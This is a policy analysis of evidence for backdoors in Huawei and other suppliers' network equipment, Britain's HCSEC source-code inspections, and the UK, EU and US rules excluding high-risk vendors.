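Bloomberg made a much more serious allegation in December 2021. It reported that in 2012 Australian intelligence officials found a malicious software update from Huawei on the network of a major Australian carrier. The update copied all the communications passing through the infected equipment, sent them to China, and deleted itself after a few days. The Australians concluded that Chinese intelligence had recruited or infiltrated Huawei technicians who maintained the network. Six former American officials said US agencies had confirmed a similar attack in the United States in 2012, but they would not describe it.

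If the story is true, it answers all four questions and is the strongest case against Huawei equipment. The sourcing is broad. Nearly two dozen former national security officials confirmed receiving briefings on the breach, and seven gave detailed accounts. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, confirmed it on the record. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee when it investigated Huawei, would not discuss the incident but confirmed that governments had seen evidence of tampered updates.

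But most of the two dozen were repeating what the Australian and American agencies had told them in briefings, so their number is strong evidence that the briefings took place but much weaker evidence that the agencies were right. Investigators had recovered only fragments of the code, which no public report contains, and reconstructed the attack with the help of informants and intercepted conversations. Two former insiders said the carrier was Optus. Optus and its rival TPG both said they had no knowledge of the incident. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's main cyber security agency, would not answer specific questions.

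In its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report*, Huawei criticized the story for quoting politicians and former officials but no independent security experts. It said that its software packages reject tampered updates, that operators decide what to install, and that service engineers cannot compile source code. If those safeguards worked in 2012 as Huawei later described them, a recruited technician would have needed help from someone with access to the software. Huawei's head of cyber security, John Suffolk, nevertheless told Bloomberg that the company regards compromised employees as a "valid threat".

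Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew about the attack, which did not require their knowledge. The House committee had already warned in 2012 that Chinese intelligence could recruit working-level technicians without the company being aware. A government that accepts the story therefore has good reason to worry about who performs maintenance, whether or not the manufacturer is honest. Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister whose government later kept Huawei out of Australian 5G, wrote in his memoirs that the ban was "not the identification of a smoking gun, but a loaded one". Huawei took this as a concession that there was no evidence. Turnbull told Bloomberg that he had deliberately not commented on that point.

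The African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa is a confusing case because there were two incidents. The Chinese government paid for the building, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied most of its computing equipment. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that the building's servers had sent large amounts of data to Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. every night for five years, and that a search had found microphones in desks and walls. The *Financial Times* published its own confirmation a few days later. China's ambassador to the African Union called the report "ridiculous and preposterous", and Huawei said its technology was not the source of the leaks.

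*Le Monde* wrote that there were backdoors in the system but did not explain how the data had left. New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) concludes that there is no public evidence of a backdoor in the Huawei equipment and that Chinese spies could have got in without Huawei's help. They could have used flaws in the equipment, and British inspectors later found many flaws in other Huawei products. They may also have got in without using a flaw, since China had built and equipped the headquarters and Chinese technicians helped to run it.

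The evidence for the second theft is stronger. In January 2020 Japan's computer emergency team warned the African Union about suspicious traffic, and the Union's staff found that hackers were stealing video from security cameras in its offices, corridors and meeting rooms. Reuters reported this from an internal memo, in a story republished by Carrier Management (2020). The security company Secureworks linked the traffic to Bronze President, a group it believes operates from China. The hackers had taken over servers in a basement across the road from the new building. The story contains no evidence that a camera maker helped them. It is unclear whether the two thefts were connected, according to *African Union headquarters hack (2020)* by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia.

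A former African Union official told Reuters that *Le Monde* had been right in 2018. He expected his old colleagues to let the new breach pass without protest because Chinese technicians kept the organisation's network running. An organisation or carrier that depends on a supplier has reasons to deny a breach or keep quiet about it, so its denial or silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

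In February 2020 US officials claimed that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through lawful-intercept interfaces, which the law requires in telecom equipment so that police can tap calls. Only the network operator is supposed to control these interfaces. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said that the United States had "evidence that Huawei has the capability", according to SiliconANGLE's *US says it has proof Huawei can spy on governments* (2020). Officials said they had known about the capability since 2009 and had shared details with Britain and Germany. They declined to say whether they had ever seen Huawei use the access and did not publish the evidence.

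An unnamed Huawei official told the *Wall Street Journal* that access without the operator's permission was "extremely implausible and would be discovered immediately". Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, argued that this amounted to admitting that such access was possible, because something impossible could not be discovered. That argument relies heavily on one official's choice of words, and Huawei denied having the capability at all in a fuller statement quoted by Android Authority (2020). Having the capability would also be unremarkable, since any maker that controls its firmware could probably give itself access. China's internet regulator made a similarly unproven accusation in 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20 chip.

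### Servers, firewalls and other equipment

The allegation closest to AI hardware came in October 2018, when *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives, working through subcontractors in China, had put tiny spy chips on server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. The story said almost 30 companies had received the boards, including Apple and Amazon. Both companies denied it in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC said they had no reason to doubt those denials, and investigators hired by Supermicro tested a sample of its boards and found nothing. In February 2021, Bloomberg published a longer story about years of secret American investigations into tampering with Supermicro products, and Supermicro denied that too.

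Neither story came with a tampered board that outside engineers could examine. This weakens the Supermicro story more than the Australian one, because the Australian update reportedly erased itself, whereas a chip soldered to a board stays there. If almost 30 companies had received such boards, someone should have been able to produce one. Adding a chip to a board is physically possible, and a factory is a sensible place to do it, but nobody has shown publicly that it happened at Supermicro.

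The case of Juniper Networks, an American company, is much better documented. In December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. One change gave an intruder administrator access, and another could let an eavesdropper read encrypted traffic. Some of the affected versions dated from 2012. Juniper's own confirmation that someone had altered its product without permission is about as clear as evidence of intent can be without identifying the culprit. Juniper did not say who was responsible. It had received no reports of anyone exploiting the code, but it warned that reading the traffic would leave no trace. A list of untrusted suppliers would not have helped Juniper's customers, because Western governments trusted Juniper.

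The clearest admission of tampering came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A 2010 NSA document, leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, opening them at a secret location, installing implants and sending them on to the buyers. The agency was describing its own work, so its intent and its use of the implants are not in doubt. Cisco, whose boxes appeared in a photograph with the document, protested to President Obama. Other leaked files describe Shotgiant, an operation in which the NSA broke into Huawei's corporate networks to look for links with the Chinese military and for ways to exploit Huawei equipment in countries such as Iran and Pakistan. Huawei points out that the operation produced no public proof of wrongdoing by the company. The leaked files contain no such proof, but Snowden copied only part of what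 the NSA knew, and he did so in 2013.

In May 2025, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that American experts taking apart Chinese solar power inverters had found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not mention. The sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many units were involved. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the accusation. A hidden radio in a machine that feeds the power grid is worrying because it could offer a way around the owner's firewall. But inverters commonly have radios for remote monitoring and repair, and a manufacturer might use the same circuit board in several models and fail to update the manual. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need to know what each radio was connected to and whether it had ever sent anything, which Reuters' sources did not say.

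Experts can disagree about whether the same code is a backdoor, as they did over the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese patient monitor. In January 2025 CISA warned that the monitor's firmware contained a backdoor. The device would send patient data to a fixed internet address that did not belong to Contec or to the hospital, and it could accept new files from there without checking them. Researchers at the security company Claroty examined the firmware and concluded within days that it was more likely badly designed than malicious. Contec's manual tells hospitals to assign that address to a server on their own internal network, so a hospital that didn't follow the manual might accidentally send patient data to a stranger.

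Claroty's explanation fits the public facts better, since the manual lists the address and a spy would be unlikely to publish it. Either explanation led to much the same practical advice, which was to take the monitor off the network. The US Food and Drug Administration said it knew of no injuries or security incidents connected with the flaw.

### Salt Typhoon

The largest known Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks did not depend on Chinese equipment. In late 2024, US officials said the Salt Typhoon hackers had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. They collected call records, listened to some conversations, and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. O'Brien had warned about spying through similar systems in 2020, but he expected the danger to come from Huawei.

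The big American carriers had largely kept Huawei out of their networks. Cisco said in February 2025 that the hackers had mostly used stolen login details on its equipment, and that in one case they had probably exploited a flaw the company had disclosed and fixed in 2018. That August, security agencies from 13 countries listed the publicly known flaws that the hackers favoured, in products from the American companies Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, and said they had not seen the hackers use any previously unknown flaw.

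The evidence so far suggests that neglected equipment from trusted suppliers has been a more proven danger than malicious suppliers. Critics of vendor bans can fairly say that China got what it wanted in Salt Typhoon without a compliant manufacturer, and that installing updates and protecting passwords would have done more good than removing Huawei equipment. That doesn't make the bans pointless, because a malicious supplier would be harder to deal with. Hackers who break in leave traces, and a carrier can throw them out and ask its supplier for help. It could not rely on that help if the supplier were working for the attackers, and a malicious update might never have appeared on a list of known flaws. Nobody can say how much worse Salt Typhoon would have been with Huawei equipment in the core of those networks.

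| Case | What someone found or alleged | Who confirmed it | Was intent shown? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision cameras, 2017 | Flaw giving a stranger control | Hikvision, CISA | No, though the code was deliberate | Yes, including attempts from Iran-linked servers in 2026 |
| Dahua cameras, 2017 | Way past the login | Dahua, CISA | No, though the finder called it a backdoor | Exploits public by May 2017 |
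| Hikvision cameras, 2021 | Flaw giving a stranger control | Hikvision, CISA | No, and the finder rejected the idea | Yes, by criminals from 2021 |
| Vodafone Italy, 2009–2012 | Remote-control service and other flaws | Vodafone, Huawei | Service deliberate, spying not shown | Vodafone found none |
| Australian carrier, 2012 | Malicious Huawei update | Former officials, with no public technical evidence | Alleged | Alleged |
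| African Union, 2012–2017 | Nightly data transfers to Shanghai | Unnamed insiders | Theft alleged, no backdoor shown | Alleged |
| African Union, 2020 | Theft of camera footage | Internal memo, with the traffic traced by outside researchers | Yes, by outside hackers | Yes |
| Lawful-intercept claim, 2020 | Secret access by Huawei | US officials, with no public evidence | Alleged | Officials would not say |
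| Supermicro servers, 2018 and 2021 | Added chips and other tampering | Bloomberg's sources only | Alleged | Alleged |
| Juniper firewalls, 2015 | Unauthorised code | Juniper | Yes, by an unnamed party | None reported |
| NSA interdiction, 2010 | Implants in intercepted shipments | The NSA's own leaked document | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese inverters, 2025 | Undocumented radios | Two unnamed sources | No | None reported |
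| Contec patient monitor, 2025 | Data sent to an outside address | CISA, with Claroty disputing the motive | No, probably poor design | None reported |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Break-ins at US carriers | US government, Cisco | Yes, by outside hackers | Yes |

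## Testing a supplier's equipment: Britain's Huawei centre

Outsiders could rarely confirm or rule out a backdoor in Huawei's products, partly because the company kept its source code private. In November 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Its staff read Huawei's source code and tested its equipment on replicas of British operators' networks. For the next decade, their findings influenced how far Britain was willing to rely on the company.

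### A centre that belonged to the company it inspected

Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid for its work, but the government controlled who could work there. Recruits had to pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold. Vetting usually took about six months, and recruits worked under escort until it was finished. One recruit who failed it in 2018 had to leave.

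In June 2013 the parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies criticised the centre as "self-policing" and recommended staffing it with employees of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* reported. Kim Darroch, then the National Security Adviser, reviewed the question and disagreed. In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) he argued that inspectors needed complete access to Huawei's code and engineers. Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of its own suppliers would have hindered outsiders. He also worried that taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers.

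Darroch wanted tighter supervision, with GCHQ leading the appointment of the centre's senior managers, outside auditors checking its independence every year, and an Oversight Board reporting to the National Security Adviser. The Board began work in 2014. The head of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a Huawei director was deputy chair. Its other members included government officials and representatives of BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement.

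The Board, whose members included Huawei executives, agreed its annual reports unanimously. It also agreed that the reports from 2018 to 2021 needed no confidential annex. These reports are therefore much better evidence about Huawei than most of what governments have published. They describe what the centre's inspectors found in actual products, in wording that Huawei's executives helped settle.

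The NCSC, the operators and the centre together chose which products to examine, aiming to cover every relevant one at least once every two years. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, including people who had accepted jobs but not started. That year it completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of larger installations, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators.

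Normally the inspectors told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters about a flaw at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, they could delay giving Huawei the full details until the operators had protected themselves, and they did so in 2019. A customer would usually want the manufacturer to know at once, so the delay makes sense only if the government thought the information might reach someone who would exploit the flaw.

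### From source code to installed device

A build process turns source code into a binary, the machine code that a processor runs. Compilers and other tools translate the source and combine it with many ready-made components. Huawei sends the binary to the operator, which loads it onto base stations and other devices. Inspectors prefer to read source code because it is far easier to understand, but the network runs the binary.

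The inspectors' findings from the source code were therefore useful only if three things were true. Huawei had to have given them all of the code. The build process had to turn that code into the released binary without adding or losing anything. And the devices in British networks had to be running that binary, without any later patch that the inspectors had not examined.

Binary equivalence means showing that the software running in a device matches what inspectors can build from the source code they examined. The British centre would build a product in Banbury and compare it with the version Huawei had released from China. The two files didn't have to be identical, but the inspectors had to be able to explain any differences easily.

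Matching the source code to the binary would have shown that the inspectors had read the right code, but they might still have missed a flaw in it. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that the link from source to binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". The test also relied on knowing what each device was running. AI chip makers try to establish this with attestation, a signed report from a device listing the firmware and settings it is running.

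The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011, but it failed at the first step because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to hand over all the source code, and it had finished resending the code by December 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

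The omission may well be innocent, since a supplier has little reason to send code for features that a customer hasn't bought. But the inspectors worked from incomplete code for about six years, and the Board's most favourable verdicts come from that period. The Board advised in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre's work gave assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". It reached a similar conclusion in its third annual report (2017), even though it had by then described both the missing code and the failure to reproduce a build.

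### Why the builds could not be repeated

To find out what was wrong, the NCSC and the centre had Huawei work on four products from different parts of its business: a broadband head end (which connects many customers' lines to the operator's network), a 4G base station, a 4G core and an optical transmission system. By the 2018 report, after much work on all sides, the centre could repeat the build of one of them, the broadband head end. The Board expected the other three to follow within months, and all of Huawei's British products by the middle of 2020.

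A year later no British operator had been able to install the broadband version, because it needed versions of other software that their networks could not support. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other products, but the centre had not finished checking them. The centre had barely started on the 4G core and had postponed the optical system until 2019.

The centre traced the trouble in every case to Huawei's build process. A build is repeatable only if the manufacturer keeps careful control of the source code, the tools and the computers that do the work. Huawei often failed to control any of them:

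- The build computers were not clean at the start. Many contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the source code on them was irrelevant.
- Many of the tools were out of support, and some could produce different output from the same input.
- Huawei's product teams and platform teams managed their source code differently. Components with the same version number could differ significantly, and some went back to an older version in a newer release.

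A mismatch between two binaries was therefore almost impossible to interpret. It could have come from an unpredictable compiler, a forgotten file on a build machine, or code inserted on purpose, so the inspectors could neither accuse Huawei nor clear it.

The disorder was a problem for Huawei too. The NCSC had little confidence that the company knew what was in its own builds, or that a flaw it fixed in one version would also be fixed in another. The disorder would presumably also make it easier for a recruited employee, the danger in Bloomberg's Australian story, to hide a change from honest colleagues.

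These were old complaints. GCHQ's security arm had demanded better control of Huawei's code and tools in 2010. The centre described many of the same problems in a 2016 report, and Huawei rejected the findings at the time. By 2019 the Board doubted that the binary equivalence trial was worth continuing. The NCSC and the centre agreed that redesigning Huawei's build process from scratch would be better.

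### What the inspectors found in the code

The inspectors found problems both in Huawei's software and in how the company built it. When the Board met in Shanghai in June 2018, the NCSC's engineers asked Huawei to search its live development database for OpenSSL, a widely used free library of encryption code. They had heard how Huawei was supposed to manage such components, and the search showed them what it did in practice. Huawei's rules allowed products to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities.

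The centre also compared two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The later one was supposed to include all of Huawei's recent improvements. The earlier version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four releases, and 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut these to six complete and 17 partial copies in the later version, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

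Huawei's own coding rules required programmers to use safer versions of certain functions that copy data in memory, because careless copying is a common source of vulnerabilities. The centre examined the software on a part of the base station that handles messages from outside and found that 9 to 22 per cent of direct calls to these functions, depending on the kind of function, still used the unsafe versions. In some places the source code appeared to call a safe function, but a definition elsewhere replaced it with an unsafe one. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were trying to conceal poor coding instead of correcting it.

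This is the closest the Board came to alleging deliberate concealment. But the Board describes people hiding poor work from their managers or from automatic checks, which happens in many companies. Still, this shows why source code can mislead an inspector who reads only part of it.

Many products also relied on an old operating system from another supplier. Mainstream support for it was about to end, though Huawei planned to maintain the products for much longer. All the system's programs shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. Moving to Huawei's own replacement also carried risks, because the NCSC had too little evidence to judge its quality and some products would need new hardware to run it.

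In September 2018 the Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Most of the plan was a general security analysis, drawn mainly from an American standards guide, and a description of how Huawei's processes were meant to work. The company had four more weeks to improve the plan but made no substantial progress. It also promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The Board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities", and noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

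### Progress in 2019 and 2020

The binary equivalence trial then went better than the Board had feared. The centre verified equivalence for eight product builds in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), so the inspectors had good grounds to believe that they had examined the software in those products. But each verification still took a special project. The NCSC wanted equivalence to result routinely from Huawei's ordinary work, and doubted that Huawei could keep achieving it.

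| Year of work | Product evaluations | Binary equivalence | Board's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One of four trial products had a repeatable build | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | That product could not be deployed, and checks on the others were unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance, limited progress |
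| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Eight builds met the test | Specific problems fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

Huawei promised binary equivalence for every official release of the carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* covers work only up to the end of that month, so the Board could not yet tell whether Huawei had kept its promise.

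Even with equivalence, the inspectors had a lot of software to inspect. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said that they all came from a single global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence for this, so it could not rely on any tests done in other countries.

The most alarming discovery of 2019 was a set of critical flaws in fixed-line broadband equipment, in the code that handled messages from users. Operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but the fix added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the flaws in Britain.

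Huawei was much better at fixing specific faults once they had been pointed out. In 2020 it dealt effectively with every vulnerability that the centre reported. By the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the circuit boards that used the old operating system. In 2020 they dealt with another 35 per cent, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to be dealt with. Yet the centre kept finding new problems of the same kinds, and the Board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality that year.

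### "Limited assurance" and no sign of state interference

From 2018 to 2020 the Board told the National Security Adviser that it could provide "only limited assurance" about the risks from Huawei's equipment. In the 2019 and 2020 reports it added that the NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Each side of the argument about Huawei has tended to quote only the finding that supports its position.

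The Board's "limited assurance" reflected a concern about the long term. It explained in 2019 that it was not commenting on how secure British networks were at the time, and that they were no more vulnerable than a year earlier. If anything, the operators could plan better because they knew about more flaws. The NCSC understood Huawei's installed products fairly well and could tell the company exactly how to repair them in an emergency, as it did once in 2019. It had no such knowledge of future products, and Huawei's engineering was too inconsistent for lessons from one product to apply to the next.

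The NCSC's belief about state interference deserves some weight, because the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency and had more access to Huawei's code than any other Western government is known to have had. It based the belief on the kind of faults the centre found, which were basic errors that attackers from many countries could exploit. Darroch had reached a similar view in 2013 about the flaws found by then. But the judgement covers only the defects the inspectors identified. A well-disguised backdoor would look like another basic error, and a state that already had hundreds of such errors to choose from might not need to plant one.

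The law firm Skadden took the 2019 findings as support for American warnings about Huawei. Its *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called them the most detailed public account by any government of security weaknesses in Huawei's products. The findings do support the view that relying on Huawei was risky, but they are much weaker evidence for Washington's more serious accusation, that Huawei was helping Chinese intelligence.

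### Why Britain changed its mind in July 2020

None of this led directly to a ban. In January 2020, after two years of "limited assurance", the NCSC still advised that operators could use Huawei in the less sensitive parts of their 5G networks, up to a cap. One condition for using a high-risk supplier was that the NCSC had a plan for managing that supplier's risks. Huawei was the only high-risk supplier with such a plan, and the centre's inspections were an essential part of it.

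American export controls then changed the products that the centre would have to inspect. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which had a modest effect on British networks. In most cases the controls applied only to products with more than 25 per cent American content, and Huawei had stockpiled parts. It also replaced many American components with chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. By December 2019 the centre had begun to examine the modified products, and the NCSC thought it could cope with them.

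On 15 May 2020 Washington closed that route. Its new rule required any chip factory in the world that used equipment based on controlled American technology to get an American licence before supplying Huawei with a chip that Huawei had helped to design. The rule applied however little American content the chip contained. Because nearly all advanced chip production depends on such equipment, the NCSC concluded that suppliers could no longer legally make HiSilicon's chips for Huawei without a licence, which it thought they were unlikely to get.

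The NCSC considered four possible outcomes. First, Huawei could break the rules, but it said it would not, and Britain would not accept its doing so. Second, Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' general-purpose chips. Fitting new chips into old designs is risky, however, and the NCSC did not trust Huawei's engineers to do it safely. Washington could also extend the rule to those chips. Third, Huawei or a partner could develop chip-making tools that relied on almost no American technology, which would normally take decades. Fourth, the United States could relax its sanctions, which looked unlikely.

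The third possibility would have been the hardest for the inspectors. Huawei would have used new, untested tools, developed in a hurry, to make new, untested chips. The centre would have had to examine the tools as well as the products, with about 40 people and little prospect of hiring many more. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in Huawei's redesigned equipment would be extremely challenging and might be impossible. It told operators not to buy 5G equipment that Huawei had redesigned because of the sanctions.

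The rule also threatened the centre's work. The centre was on the Entity List because it was part of Huawei's British company, and the new restrictions appeared to stop Huawei from sending it affected products, designs or binaries. An American measure against Huawei would thus have prevented a close American ally from inspecting Huawei's equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list.

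On 14 July 2020 ministers told the House of Commons (*UK Telecommunications*, 2020) that Britain could no longer be confident of guaranteeing the security of Huawei's future 5G equipment, and that operators would have to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by 2027. The inspectors had not found anything worse in Huawei's code than before. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributed the change in policy to Huawei's altered circumstances and defended the earlier policy of managing the risk.

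There were also political reasons for the decision. It suited the prime minister, Boris Johnson, because many Conservative MPs were demanding a tougher line, according to a comment quoted in the New Statesman. A trade-press article, *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, described the technical argument as plausible but argued that the reversal made the earlier policy look as if it had "flimsy foundations". That criticism is a little unfair, because the NCSC had always said that its confidence depended on knowing the particular products. But a foreign government did remove that condition overnight.

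The technical case is also stronger for stopping purchases than for removing equipment already installed. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security at Surrey University, told the New Statesman that the centre had already vetted the installed equipment, and the NCSC's plan continued to cover it. The NCSC considered removing all Huawei equipment from fixed and mobile networks but decided that replacing so much in a short time would be more dangerous than keeping it. It let Huawei keep supplying fibre broadband equipment for a transitional period because Nokia was then the only established alternative. A slower removal from 5G networks is easier to defend, because operators might eventually be unable to replace or upgrade their Huawei equipment with anything the NCSC could assess.

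### Could Huawei ever have passed?

The Board wrote in both 2019 and 2020 that the discovery of so many faults showed the British model "working properly". This view has considerable merit. The inspectors found serious flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them in Britain, operators received advice about their own networks, and Huawei corrected problems it had ignored or denied for years. A government that had simply banned new purchases would have known much less about the Huawei equipment still in its networks.

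The case against the model is that no result could have cleared Huawei. The Board wanted lasting improvement across several versions of several products, and said that one good build would prove nothing. That is reasonable, since a company can take special care over a single product it knows will be inspected, but the Board never defined how much improvement would be enough. The number of flaws found was not a useful measure either. It rose roughly in line with the number of evaluations in 2018, and much faster than the number of evaluations in 2019. The NCSC attributed the second increase to better inspection tools and a few badly written components, not to a decline in Huawei's products. A fall might equally have meant that the inspections had become less thorough.

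Better engineering would have removed only one of the reasons for distrust. The NCSC also cited Chinese law, the Chinese state's record of cyber attacks on Britain, Huawei's large share of the British market and the effect of American sanctions. No inspection could show that later updates would be safe. Binary equivalence would have helped a little if the centre had checked every update before operators installed it. But the centre had far too few staff to do that quickly, and operators cannot wait months to install an urgent security patch.

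The two arguments are compatible, because the government set up the centre to manage the risks of equipment that operators were already using. The centre gave Britain a way to find and repair faults, and it showed clearly that Huawei's engineering was poor. Inspection cannot show that a supplier is trustworthy, though ministers and the public might have expected that from the centre after the reassuring reports of 2016 and 2017.

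The centre also needed Huawei's cooperation. Ernst & Young auditors had no major concerns about the centre's independence, but they repeatedly found that Huawei delivered some equipment late. In 2020 a contractual issue linked to uncertainty about new telecoms legislation limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine, and the Board objected strongly.

Huawei complained that nobody asked its competitors to do the same. After the 2019 report, Guo Ping, one of its rotating chairmen, said that Huawei was setting an example by opening its source code and that he hoped other vendors would follow, according to the South China Morning Post. Guo had an obvious interest in drawing attention away from Huawei's faults, but he had a point. RUSI suggested that Britain might have examined Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's. The Board measured Huawei against good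 industry practice and published no similar tests of Ericsson or Nokia, so it is hard to know how much worse Huawei's software was than theirs, or how much safer British networks would become when operators replaced it.

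## Writing the ban: what it covers and what escapes it

Britain's July 2020 decision on Huawei did not become a legal duty until October 2022. Ministers first had to get the Telecommunications (Security) Act through Parliament and consult Huawei and the operators. In the meantime they set dates they had no power to enforce, telling operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and to stop installing it by the end of September 2021.

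A government that wants to keep out a supplier has to decide whom its rules will bind. Britain gave orders to network operators. The United States first restricted public money and later used its power to decide which electronic devices may be sold. Each kind of rule covers only some of the ways equipment reaches its users.

### Orders to operators and ministries

On 13 October 2022 the British government designated Huawei a high-risk vendor and sent a legal direction to 35 broadband and mobile operators, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued directive on Huawei exclusion from 5G networks in UK*. The direction set the earliest removal dates for the places where a hostile supplier could do the most harm.

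| Deadline | What operators had to do |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2022 | Stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
| 28 January 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security |
| 31 October 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35 per cent of the full-fibre access network |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from the network core |
| 31 December 2025 | Remove Huawei's high-capacity transmission equipment from core networks |
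| 31 December 2027 | Remove Huawei from all parts of 5G networks |

The deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the 5G core was originally January 2023. According to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*, BT blamed Covid lockdowns for delays, and its chief executive warned that removing the equipment too quickly could cause outages. The UK government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* moved the deadline to December 2023 and required operators to report progress twice that year.

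The direction binds only public communications providers, so it does not cover a factory that runs its own 5G network or a hospital with Hikvision cameras. For cameras, the government relied on its position as a customer. In November 2022 the Cabinet Office minister Oliver Dowden told departments to stop equipping sensitive sites with surveillance cameras from companies subject to China's National Intelligence Law. He also told them to keep such cameras off their core networks and to consider replacing existing ones. This needed no Act of Parliament, but it applied only to government departments, so councils and schools could keep buying Hikvision cameras.

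In February 2023, Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, promised to find and remove Hikvision and Dahua devices at defence sites. James Paterson, an opposition senator, had questioned departments and counted more than 900 of the two companies' devices in government buildings. Keeping such a promise requires a count like Paterson's, because a department can't remove cameras it doesn't know it has.

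The European Union has been trying to replace advice with law. Members applied its voluntary 2020 5G toolbox very unevenly. BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* contrasts Sweden and France with the many members that relied mainly on non-binding guidance. Sweden adopted binding measures, and France can refuse or time-limit authorisation for high-risk equipment.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a binding regulation that would let it designate a non-EU country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), those suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public contracts, and the Commission could order companies in any critical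 sector to phase out equipment they had bought lawfully. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from publication of the supplier list to remove high-risk components from key functions such as the 5G core, according to CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*.

The proposal had not become law by July 2026. The member states asked for more clarity in a progress report on 22 May. On 9 June several telecoms ministers called the system for excluding suppliers the most controversial part of the text, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and some are reluctant to let Brussels decide which suppliers their operators must remove.

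### What each American rule stops

Section 889 of the 2019 defence act applies to the government's own spending. Since August 2019 it has barred federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua or Hytera for the uses that the act restricts. Since August 2020 it has also barred them from signing contracts with companies that use such equipment, even if the use has nothing to do with the contract. An American engineering firm therefore has to check its own office network if it wants to sell to the Pentagon, but not if it does no federal business.

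The FCC's subsidy rule similarly left carriers free to buy Huawei equipment with their own money. To reach private buyers, the agency used its power to authorise devices, which was meant to prevent radio interference. Almost every electronic device gives off some radio energy, so most new models need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them. In November 2022 the agency stopped authorising equipment on the Covered List, which allowed it to keep a supplier out of the whole market. The full rules took effect on 6 February 2023 (FCC, 2023).

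By statute, though, the FCC's marketing rules don't apply to devices sold for use by the federal government. Without Section 889, federal agencies would be among the few American buyers still allowed to order a new Huawei switch.

| American rule | Date | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, purchases | August 2019 | Federal agencies buying the equipment | Everyone else |
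| Section 889, contractors | August 2020 | Agencies hiring companies that use it | Companies without federal contracts |
| Subsidy rule | 2020 | Carriers spending federal subsidies on it | Carriers' own money |
| New models | November 2022 | New authorisations | Older models, parts |
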